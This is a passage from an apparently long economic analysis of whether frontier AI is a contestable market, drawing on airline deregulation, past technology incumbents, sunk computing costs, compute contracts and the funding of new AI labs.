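Passengers were also less willing to switch than the theory assumed. They preferred airlines whose schedules and reliability they knew, so a new airline had to advertise heavily, and it could not recover that spending if it left the market. American Airlines introduced the first frequent-flier programme in 1981, and according to the Cato Institute every airline had one within five years. The free trips these programmes offered were worth most on airlines that flew almost everywhere. Travel agents booked seats through computer systems that large airlines owned, and regulators had to intervene to stop those airlines from using the systems to favour their own flights.

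Incumbents could also respond very quickly. The Cato Institute gives a figure of roughly 80,000 fare changes a day across the industry. At that speed, even a small sunk cost makes hit-and-run entry unprofitable. Some incumbents did more than match fares. Snider's *Predatory Incentives and Predation Policy* describes how American responded to small low-cost entrants on four routes from its Dallas-Fort Worth hub by cutting fares and adding a lot of capacity. The Department of Justice sued American in May 1999 and lost, and any airline considering entry could see what response to expect.

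In The American Prospect (1992), a supporter of deregulation described entering the airline business in 1984 with a fleet of efficient wide-body jets and finding that his company, Air America, could not compete with the established carriers. He still opposed bringing back fare control, but he now thought that government had to intervene to preserve competition.

Bailey's own research moved in the same direction. In 1988 she and Jeffrey Williams published *Sources of Economic Rent in the Deregulated Airline Industry*. Little such rent would exist if airline markets were perfectly contestable. Amavilah reports that Richard Gilbert, who reviewed the wider evidence in 1989, thought potential competition was important, but perhaps less so than the theory implied.

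### Southwest at the next gate

The early studies could not easily separate the effect of a threat of entry from the effects of other differences between routes. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, avoided this problem by following the expansion of Southwest Airlines, the best-known low-fare carrier, from 1993 to 2004.

Suppose Southwest already flies from Cleveland and then opens at Washington Dulles, but doesn't yet fly between the two. It now has staff and gates at both airports. Goolsbee and Syverson estimated that in this position Southwest had an 18.5% chance of starting the route in any given quarter, about 70 times the chance when it served only one of the airports. At that rate it would enter more than half of such routes within a year. They found 704 routes threatened in this way and compared the incumbents' fares with their fares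 on the same routes two to three years earlier.

| Stage | Incumbents' average fare compared with two to three years before the threat |
|---|---|
| Two quarters before Southwest opens at the second airport | 12% lower |
| The quarter it opens there | 17% lower |
| Three or more quarters later, if it still does not fly the route | 24% lower |
| The quarter it starts flying the route | 21% lower |
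| Three or more quarters after that | 29% lower |

More than half of the eventual fall in fares came before Southwest began flying the route. Fares started to drop at about the time incumbents would have heard that Southwest was coming, since it usually announced a new airport about six months before starting service there.

Cheaper fuel or lower airport charges cannot easily explain this. After allowing for fares on the same airlines' other routes from the same airports, Goolsbee and Syverson still found a 15% fall by the time Southwest opened. The cuts were also narrowly targeted. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago's Midway airport, fares on the equivalent route from O'Hare, across the city, did not change significantly.

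These results are evidence that potential competition restrains fares, but also evidence against perfect contestability. Southwest had existed for decades, and other airlines had suitable planes nearby, yet until Southwest came close to entering the incumbents' routes, they charged fares that they could afford to cut by a sixth. Deregulation was at least 15 years old by then, so it is hard to attribute the high fares to the transition from regulation.

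It is less clear why incumbents cut fares early, since an airline that can reprice overnight could keep its high fares until Southwest's first flight and match it then. They may have been trying to keep Southwest out. Goolsbee and Syverson looked at 223 routes where it was too late for that, because Southwest had announced them in advance and began flying them as soon as it opened at the second airport. Fares on these routes did not fall significantly before the flights began. But the estimates were too imprecise to establish that incumbents behaved differently there than on routes where Southwest might still have been deterred, and Goolsbee and Syverson were reluctant to make much of the comparison. Another possibility is that incumbents expected Southwest to come anyway and wanted to win their customers' loyalty first. They do not seem to have relied on extra capacity, since the number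 of seats and flights showed no clear increase and planes flew fuller.

Sweeting, Roberts and Gedge (2020), in *A model of dynamic limit pricing*, developed the deterrence explanation. In their model, the incumbent knows something about the route that the outsider does not, and this information affects how much the outsider could expect to earn there. A low fare signals that entry would be unprofitable. The incumbent has to keep sending the signal for as long as the outsider is waiting, which helps make the price cuts large. When they calibrated the model to airline data, it predicted a pattern of cuts across routes similar to the one that occurred. This shows that deterrence could account for the cuts, but it does not rule out loyalty as part of the reason.

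Morrison (2001), in *Actual, Adjacent, and Potential Competition*, estimated that Southwest saved passengers $12.9 billion in 1998, of which only $3.4 billion came directly from its own low fares. The other $9.5 billion came from its competitive effect on routes it flew, routes from neighbouring airports and routes it might have entered, so the share due to potential entry alone is unclear. The total may also be too high, because Goolsbee and Syverson found no significant effect at neighbouring airports.

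Southwest was an unusually threatening potential entrant. Gayle and Wu (2013) studied potential entrants more generally and found that incumbents may not treat an airline as a threat just because it serves both ends of a route. Incumbents cut fares by more when the potential entrant had a hub at one or both ends, and they raised fares when it was their alliance partner.

Potential entry held down air fares, but only partly, and its effect was strongest when incumbents could identify the entrant, believed it could compete and saw it getting close. If a dominant AI developer behaved the same way, it would pay little attention to the general possibility of entry. But it might well start cutting prices months before a well-funded rival with chips and researchers in place released its first model, unless that rival was also its business partner.

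## How have dominant technology companies lost or kept their position?

Earlier technology leaders are a better guide than airlines to how a dominant AI developer might lose its position. An airline route changes little from year to year, but a computing company may have to compete with a product that did not exist when it became dominant. The table compares five well-known cases.

| Leader | Period of dominance | Challenger | What the challenger sold | What the leader did |
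|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, business computing | At least 1964 to about 1990 | Makers of minicomputers, workstations and PCs | New kinds of computer | Built a successful PC, then ended its PC division's independence |
| Microsoft, PC software | Since about 1990 | Netscape, then Apple and Google | A web browser, then smartphones | Defeated Netscape but failed in phones |
| AltaVista and Yahoo, web search | Mid-1990s to about 2000 | Google | A better search engine | Built general-purpose websites; Yahoo hired Google to run its search |
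| Nokia and BlackBerry, mobile phones | Nokia about 14 years, BlackBerry a few | Apple, then makers of Android phones | A new kind of phone | Kept their own software for years, then switched |
| Google, web search | Since the early 2000s | Microsoft's Bing, then AI chatbots | A similar search engine, then a new product | Paid to be the default and added AI to search |

### The cost of running two businesses

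IBM dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers on which big companies ran their operations. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, by Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), describes how IBM's challengers grew outside that market. Digital Equipment Corporation sold minicomputers to engineers before it tried to win IBM's business customers. Small firms such as Apple sold the first personal computers to hobbyists.

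IBM responded to the minicomputer with a compromise machine, priced below its mainframes but above competing minicomputers and only partly compatible with the mainframes. Customers largely rejected it. For the PC, IBM therefore let a small group in Florida ignore company procedure and act like an entrant. The group had under a year to design a machine, so it used other firms' parts, including an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. It sold the PC through retailers such as Sears. By 1984 the PC division's revenue exceeded $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company had it been independent.

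The success of IBM's PC division caused trouble elsewhere in the company. A home version of the PC sold badly, and mainframe managers worried that flawed PCs would hurt IBM's reputation for reliability. IBM's sales force was competing with outside shops for the same customers. In January 1985 IBM ended the division's independence. Its PCs then came out later than competitors' and at higher prices. When IBM tried to move buyers to a design that it alone controlled, the makers of compatible PCs agreed on an alternative.

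Bresnahan and colleagues argue that even a well-managed incumbent with plenty of money may be unable to copy an entrant because of diseconomies of scope, which arise when two businesses cost more to run together than apart. A company can build a separate factory for a new business, but both businesses must share its reputation with the same customers. IBM's mainframe buyers wanted reliability and slow, predictable upgrades, while PC buyers wanted cheap machines quickly.

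The explanation fits IBM's history well, but Bresnahan and colleagues concede that nobody can say how an independent PC division would have done. The PC alone also didn't end IBM's dominance of business computing. The serious challenge to mainframes came about a decade later, and more from minicomputers and workstations than from PCs.

### Microsoft's two challenges

By the mid-1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on about 100 million PCs. Netscape's browser didn't compete with any product Microsoft then sold, but it made Netscape a potential competitor to Windows because developers could write programs to run inside the browser on any computer. Buyers would then have less reason to insist on Windows. Microsoft's leaders turned down a proposal to build a browser in April 1994. A year later, Bill Gates changed his mind after spending most of a night using the web, and wrote a memo called "The Internet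 Tidal Wave".

Microsoft set up a separate division to build its web browser. The division grew to 4,500 people, and in about two and a half years the browser was nearly as good as Netscape's. Microsoft also required PC makers to install its browser and threatened those that installed Netscape's. To win over AOL, the largest internet provider, it gave AOL a place on the Windows desktop, which hurt its own online service. A US appeals court ruled in 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly, but by then Microsoft had already won the browser market from Netscape.

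Once the danger had passed, Microsoft put the Windows managers in charge of the browser. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that this protected two very profitable products, Windows and Office, but left most of the new business on the web to companies such as Google and Facebook. The threat of entry had made Microsoft work very hard, but only while the threat lasted, and Microsoft put part of that effort into shutting the entrant out.

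Microsoft did worse in smartphones. It had sold phone software for years before Apple released the iPhone in 2007, but few people bought phones that ran Windows Phone, the redesigned system it released in 2010. It then bought Nokia's phone business and in 2015 wrote off $7.6 billion, mostly from that purchase. Although the smartphone market became larger than the PC market, Windows still runs most PCs.

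### When the new product replaces the old one

AltaVista and Yahoo fared worse because Google competed for the same searches. A user could switch by typing a different address, and Google's results were better. Yahoo also helped Google by hiring it to supply the results on Yahoo's own site from 2000 until 2004. Neither company had dominated search as Google later would, so their quick defeat may be weak evidence of how long an entrenched leader lasts.

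Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones from 1998 to 2012, with factories, a famous brand and shops selling its phones almost everywhere. Touchscreen phones with large app stores made those strengths much less valuable. Nokia gave up on its own smartphone software in 2011 and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014. But touchscreen phones did not displace established makers immediately. Annual revenue at BlackBerry's maker, for example, kept growing until early 2011, more than three years after the iPhone went on sale.

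### Assets that an entrant needs

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, expect incumbents to do better in AI. They build on the economist David Teece's 1986 argument that an innovator's profits depend partly on how easily others can copy the innovation and partly on who controls the complementary assets, meaning the other things a firm needs to sell it. For example, the patents on synthetic insulin formulations expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

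Azoulay and colleagues identify six such assets in AI:

- computing power for training
- the capacity to serve a model to many users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- training data that is not public
- feedback from users that improves the model

They predict that a few firms will control enough of these to dominate the most capable models. Newcomers would mostly build applications on those models and depend on the firms that own them, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google.

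Safety work may help an incumbent keep its position, which complicates the idea that competition squeezes out such work. An incumbent that has already built and demonstrated safety systems may find it easier to satisfy regulators and the public, and strict safety rules could add to its lead. Because this spending would protect the incumbent's rents, it would not depend on having spare resources.

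Azoulay and colleagues draw some evidence on copying from a leak in March 2023, when someone posted the parameters of Meta's first Llama model online. By the end of the year, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Customers nevertheless kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests that access to a good model was not enough to compete with those companies.

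Azoulay and colleagues' prediction that a few firms would dominate looks weaker now than it did in 2024, when they last revised their paper. The OECD has counted many new developers since then. Azoulay and colleagues had allowed for something like this, noting that cheaper methods of training and adapting models can make a large computing budget less important. They also thought that new firms might come to control an asset whose importance nobody had yet recognised.

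An entrant can also get complementary assets from an incumbent. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by late 2023, and Microsoft's cloud ran OpenAI's models. Control of computing power and distribution may therefore have more effect on who shares in an entrant's profits than on whether it can enter. But an incumbent can also refuse to provide its assets. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results so that ChatGPT could check its answers against current web pages, and Google declined.

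### Google and the chatbots

That refusal appears in a US court's 2025 ruling on Google, one of two that year in which judges had to decide how much new competition mattered. Judge Amit Mehta had found in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. For more than a decade, Google had paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers to make its search engine the default. These agreements kept rivals from getting the search data they needed to improve, and Google earned monopoly profits on the advertisements beside its results.

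In September 2025, when choosing a remedy in that case, Mehta wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and no new competitor had entered. Tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, but chatbots were not close to replacing search. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, but Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it began putting AI-written summaries above some results.

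Google was much weaker in chatbots. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 it had about 85% of the American market and Google's Gemini had 7%. This supports Bresnahan and colleagues' view that a strong incumbent can struggle in a new business, although Google had time to catch up after December 2024. Google was also checking whether Gemini took searches away from its search business. So far Gemini had not taken a significant number, and people rarely used chatbots for the shopping searches that attract advertisers.

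Mehta treated chatbots as a possible future threat that did not yet limit Google's power. He barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine, browser, assistant or Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. But he let it keep its Chrome browser. He also let it continue paying for default placement, because a ban could badly hurt the companies that received the payments.

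At the first trial, in late 2023, no witness testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in 2025, the first witness put it at the centre of the case. If the industry did not expect the threat in 2023, the threat can hardly have held down Google's advertising prices before then.

The final judgment came in December 2025 and lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Both sides appealed early in 2026. Google maintains that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it was the best search engine, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government wants the appeals court to make Mehta consider harsher remedies. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists support the government in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus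 Brief*. They object that Google can keep making the payments that helped entrench its monopoly. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21.

### Meta and TikTok

Judge James Boasberg of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, ruled for Meta in November 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued in 2020, alleging that Meta kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In his *Memorandum Opinion*, Boasberg accepted that social networking might once have been a separate market, but wrote that it was no longer distinct from other social media. According to Steptoe's *Musings on Meta*, he found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had developed nearly identical features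 and that people used them as alternatives.

TikTok, unlike the chatbots in the Google case, had already won over many of the incumbent's users, so the Meta ruling is about actual rather than potential entry. The ruling is also narrow. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) notes that the FTC had to prove a current or imminent violation, so Judge Boasberg did not need to decide whether Meta had been a monopolist earlier. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

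A company can lose its monopoly in the legal sense and still earn rents. Stucke and Ezrachi note in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that Meta's market value rose by nearly $200 billion in one day in February 2024, when TikTok was already a major competitor. Investors evidently expected Meta's profits to continue.

### How long can slack last?

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how long dominance lasts, because people remember dramatic falls. Suppose 100 companies each have a 5% chance every year of losing their dominance. After ten years about 40 will have lost it, having lasted about five years on average. Someone who studied only those 40 would conclude that dominance lasts about five years, although the average for all 100 will eventually be 20.

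Statistics on ordinary companies don't establish how long dominant ones keep their position. Stucke and Ezrachi cite a finding that half of American listed companies disappear within about 10.5 years, and another that 209 failed platforms mostly lasted about five years. But few listed companies are ever dominant, and a sample of failures can't show how long the survivors last. Stucke and Ezrachi themselves contrast these figures with the long dominance of Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. A fair test would follow every company that was dominant in a given year, such as 1990.

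Google's two decades of dominance also fit both explanations. Its dominance may have lasted because Google controlled default placement and search data, or because no sufficiently different technology arrived until 2022. Either way, the threat of entry did not prevent Google from earning large rents for a long time. Google did have to spend some of those rents defending its position, including more than $26 billion on default placement in 2021.

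The histories suggest that a well-protected leader can underperform for decades without losing its position, and often for several years after a serious challenger appears. IBM's mainframe business stayed strong for most of the 1980s, after the PC had arrived. A dominant AI developer might have less time. IBM was protected because its customers had built their own software around its machines, and Google because it had paid to be the default search engine on most phones. Without such protection, an AI developer would be more like AltaVista, whose users left within a few years for a better search engine that was free to try.

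## How much of the cost of entering frontier AI is lost on exit?

Reaching the frontier costs billions of dollars, but a failed challenger's losses would depend on how much it could recover by selling or renting out what it had bought.

### Where the money goes

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated the cost of developing several leading models, counting experiments as well as the final training run. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%. The staff figure was high partly because developers pay researchers in equity. Excluding equity, it fell to 19–33%.

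More recent data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, also show that research computing was the largest expense at each of three developers. It made up 42% of spending at Anthropic in 2025, 45% at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies much smaller than Anthropic.

Spending on research computing is growing quickly. OpenAI's was about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, four times what it spent on computing to serve customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

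### Experiments cost more than the final run

The final training run produces the model that a developer releases. Before that, the developer tests ideas on a smaller scale, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or about $500 million, compared with $4.5 billion for everything else. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model.

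A company that gives up cannot recover the money it spent on experiments. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so it was renting time on other companies' chips, and used time can't be resold. Owning the chips makes little difference, because a year of experiments uses up a year of their working life. The results might be valuable to another developer, but they are hard to sell because a buyer can't judge them without learning what they are, and many spread anyway through publications and rumours.

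A follower may also be able to skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final training runs, since they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is inconclusive. Followers can also learn directly from the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. A company that saves money by copying has less to lose if it exits, but it usually starts with a model that is already behind.

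### What used chips are worth

A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning it. Other AI developers and cloud companies can use the same servers, so an owner that no longer needs them has potential buyers.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has shown that those buyers can include a direct competitor. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's account of an agreement to rent capacity in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. SpaceX had not left the market and was still training its next Grok model, but a developer that did leave could try to rent out all its chips in the same way.

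SpaceX made the deal during a shortage, when companies that couldn't get the newest chips were turning to older ones. Nvidia's H100 chip went on sale in 2022 and would normally be losing value by now. Instead, its rent rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The much newer B200 rented for $6.75. By late November its rent was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), although the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Scarce memory has also helped used chips keep their value, because memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components and the shortage therefore makes new chips more expensive.

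Some of this demand could outlast the shortage. Epoch AI finds that companies other than the leading developers use most of the world's AI computing power. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models will keep older chips useful for longer. Ornn runs a trading platform for computing power, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

An owner still can't count on a good price. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour, while the typical advertised rent was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nobody knows how long today's chips will be worth running, either. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three.

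An industry-wide slump is the greatest danger to the resale value of a challenger's assets. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out in 1992 that the best buyers for a failed firm's specialised equipment are usually its competitors, which may be short of money at the same time. A challenger that failed while demand for AI was still growing could probably find a buyer for its chips, perhaps the incumbent. In a slump, many owners would be trying to sell to a few buyers at once.

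Lenders have had to price this risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stopped paying, the investors could recover some of their money from the sale of the chips. Broadcom, which gains from sales of these chips, also guaranteed $30 billion of the debt. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. Part of that difference arises because the guaranteed lenders are repaid first. Investors were evidently willing to provide only 13% of the money without a guarantee, relying on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips.

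### Contracts that are hard to leave

A developer can rent chips instead of buying them, but suppliers often want a commitment of several years. Anthropic had to disclose its commitments before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The table draws on Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and, for the SpaceX total, Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

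| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | End date | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver capacity |
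| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, under the May 2026 agreements |

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations totaled $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half falls due by the end of 2030. Kahn reports that Anthropic's contracts with customers were worth only about $10.8 billion in future revenue in June 2026, and that many customers can leave with little or no notice.

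These obligations are only partly sunk. If Anthropic no longer needed the capacity, it would still owe the money, but another company might take over the capacity if the supplier agreed. A challenger would also need much less capacity than Anthropic until it had customers.

An entrant can reduce its loss on exit by buying computing under short-term contracts, but its running costs will then be higher than the incumbent's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that this was significantly more expensive than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. Computing and infrastructure took 58 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. If a challenger with the same revenue and computing needs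 paid 50% more for these, it would spend an extra 29 cents per dollar of revenue.

Either side can also give short notice. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move out of SpaceX's data centres would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

### The model, the staff, the data and the customers

A trained model loses value once people can get one as good for free. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If a company trained a frontier model in January and tried to sell it in June, buyers could probably download an equivalent.

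Newer models are also cheaper to run. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% within 20 months of GPT-4's release. Based on the leaderboard scores they give, users would by then have preferred OpenAI's latest model to the original GPT-4 about 71% of the time. Few customers would still have chosen to pay for the original, regardless of what it had cost to train.

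A model keeps some commercial value after a free equivalent appears. Ornn found that a closed model costs about five times as much per task as the cheapest comparable open-weight one, and customers still buy closed models. They may be paying for reliability and support, or for a service they already use. An exiting company could sell that business as a going concern, but the model's weights alone would sell for much less.

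Wages are sunk too, but staff who accept shares instead of cash bear part of the loss, since the shares may be worthless if the company fails. This reduces how much outside investors could lose, but only if researchers are willing to take that risk at a new company.

Data is more disputed. Alden Abbott and Satya Marar do not consider it a barrier to entry. Followers catch up quickly even though they start without the leaders' years of user conversations, which supports this view. Developers can also generate training data with existing models. But even a cost too small to deter entry can be sunk. For example, a licence to train on a publisher's archive has little use for a company that has stopped training models, and the publisher may not let the company resell it.

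The same is true of advertising and of free services that attract users. Epoch AI's breakdown puts everything except computing and staff at 15% of spending at Z.ai and 27% at MiniMax, so purchased data and marketing together probably cost much less than computing. Many of Anthropic's business customers can leave at short notice, so a challenger could win customers quickly but also lose them before recovering what it spent to attract them.

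### Why the cost of entry grows with the market

The discussion so far has taken the cost of entry as given. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms in some industries raise this cost themselves. If buyers readily switch to a better product, each firm has reason to spend more on research or advertising, and a larger market makes the extra spending more worthwhile. Sutton called these costs endogenous sunk costs.

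In a simple version of Sutton's model, N identical firms share a market with total annual sales of S. Each firm first pays for a level of quality, then chooses how much to produce (Cournot competition). Each earns S/N² before subtracting what it paid for quality. If quality is the same for everyone and entry costs a fixed $1 billion, a market with $9 billion of sales has room for three firms, and a market with $900 billion has room for thirty.

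Now let the firms choose their quality, and suppose that doubling it costs eight times as much. Each firm will then spend

2S(N − 1)² / 3N³

on quality. With three firms, each spends about 9.9% of total sales and earns 11.1%, so all three survive. With four, each would spend 9.4% and earn only 6.3%. The market therefore has room for three firms whether its sales are $9 billion or $900 billion, but the spending each needs to keep up rises from $0.9 billion to $89 billion.

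Spending on AI has followed a similar path. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Some of this increase pays for serving more customers, which Sutton's theory does not address. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a shortage of capacity could send customers to competitors, so rivalry is probably part of the reason.

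Korinek and Vipra also predict a tendency towards concentration, but for a different reason. Besides economies of scale from spreading training costs over many customers, they point to economies of scope, the opposite of IBM's diseconomies. For example, the same model can write computer code and summarise documents. If these economies are strong enough, the market becomes a natural monopoly.

A natural monopoly can still be contestable if an entrant can recover its costs when it leaves. Entrants face worse prospects in Sutton's argument, because their costs are sunk and grow as the market becomes more attractive. A lone leader also fares worse, since the example ends with three well-matched firms. The market in November 2024 looked more like that outcome than like one dominated by a single firm. Korinek and Vipra calculated that users would prefer OpenAI's top-ranked model to Anthropic's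 fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time.

Sutton's model fits AI less well where followers can copy. In the model, a firm can match a competitor's quality only by spending as much as the competitor did. An AI developer that waits a few months may be able to match that quality for much less, which would explain why so many developers have entered while the leaders' spending has soared.

### What a failed challenger would lose

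Suppose a challenger builds a one-gigawatt data centre for $38 billion. In the first year it spends $0.9 billion on running it and $5 billion on staff and data, then gives up without having sold anything. It has paid out $43.9 billion. If a shortage lets it sell the data centre for the original price, it loses $5.9 billion, or 13% of the total. If a year's wear has reduced the price to $32 billion, it loses 27%. If a slump then halves that price to $16 billion, it loses 64%. The resale prices are assumptions, but the example shows that the share lost depends heavily on them.

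In the table below, the sizes come from the sources already discussed, and the recoverable shares are rough estimates based on the same evidence.

| Cost | Rough size | Estimated share recoverable on exit |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre and its chips | $38 billion per gigawatt | 80–100% after a year if demand is strong; 40% or less in a slump |
| Long-term computing contracts | At least $276 billion owed by Anthropic to three suppliers | Most if another company takes over the capacity; otherwise little |
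| Experiments | About $4.5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 | Almost none |
| Final training runs | About $0.5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 | Little once open-weight models catch up, in about four months |
| Research staff | 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, including shares | None of the wages already paid |
| Licensed data, marketing and other costs | 15–27% of spending at Z.ai and MiniMax | Little, unless a buyer takes over the whole business |

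A challenger can recover most of its spending on chips if it leaves at a good time, but very little of its spending on making a better model. If it does its own frontier research, it will have sunk nearly all its fixed costs before its first sale. In the earlier example of hit-and-run entry, such a challenger would have to sell at just under the monopoly price for nine months to break even. A leader that can change its prices within a day would not give it that long, so hit-and-run entry at the frontier is implausible.

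A challenger that intends to stay may still find entry worthwhile. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion. Revenue from customers had paid for most of its spending. A newcomer facing a dominant developer would have to persuade investors that it could also win enough customers to cover most of its spending.

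Hit-and-run entry is much more practical for a company that downloads an open-weight model and rents chips by the hour. It has almost no sunk research costs and can stop renting when the prices it can charge fall. But it can only offer what open-weight models can already do, so the threat of its entry should hold down prices for capabilities that are several months old much more than for the leader's newest model.

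## Who could enter frontier AI, and with what people and money?

Few firms could raise the billions of dollars needed to challenge a dominant AI developer, or find people who know how to spend the money well. The plausible challengers are labs started by researchers who have left an established developer, large technology companies with their own data centres, Chinese developers, and customers or cloud providers that begin making their own models. Many already sell models in late 2026, but they would become potential entrants to the frontier if one developer pulled well ahead.

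### Researchers who leave

Training a frontier model takes a lot of unpublished knowledge, such as which ideas have already failed and how to keep a training run going when some of its thousands of chips break. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid departing employees to work for a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids researchers to take code or documents, but they can use their general skill and experience.

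The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that employees' freedom to join competitors helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston, where courts enforced noncompete clauses. Some AI researchers elsewhere have less freedom to move. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was keeping some departing staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year.

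Investors will fund a team before it has a product. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks in July 2026 to raise about $200 million for a drug-discovery company that had no name. Wang disputed the figures. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. By 2 December it had raised $1.2 billion and had a team of 43, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). That is about $28 million per person.

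Money can be easier to find than the right people. The organisers of Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos backs, offered the researchers Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik a 35% stake and described more than $2 billion in funding, according to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026). The pair built their own company instead. Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026, but it aims to automate the manufacture of complex physical systems and may never compete with chatbots.

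The table shows what five research labs have raised. The figures for Safe Superintelligence come from IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) and 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Those for Thinking Machines Lab come from 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* and Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026) covers Flapping Airplanes and the first round for Mirendil, which announced its second round itself (Mirendil, 2026).

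| Lab | Date | Amount | Valuation | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | About $5 billion | No product as of August 2026 |
| | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | |
| | July 2026 | $5 billion from Nvidia (reported) | – | |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Tinker, a service for adapting models; Inkling, an open-weight model |
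| | November 2026 | $5 billion (in preparation) | Up to $40 billion | |
| Flapping Airplanes | January 2026 | $180 million | About $1.5 billion | No product as of October 2026 |
| | October 2026 | $1 billion | $6 billion | |
| Mirendil | June 2026 | $200 million | – | Fern, a coding model; Lor, a system of research agents, in private testing |
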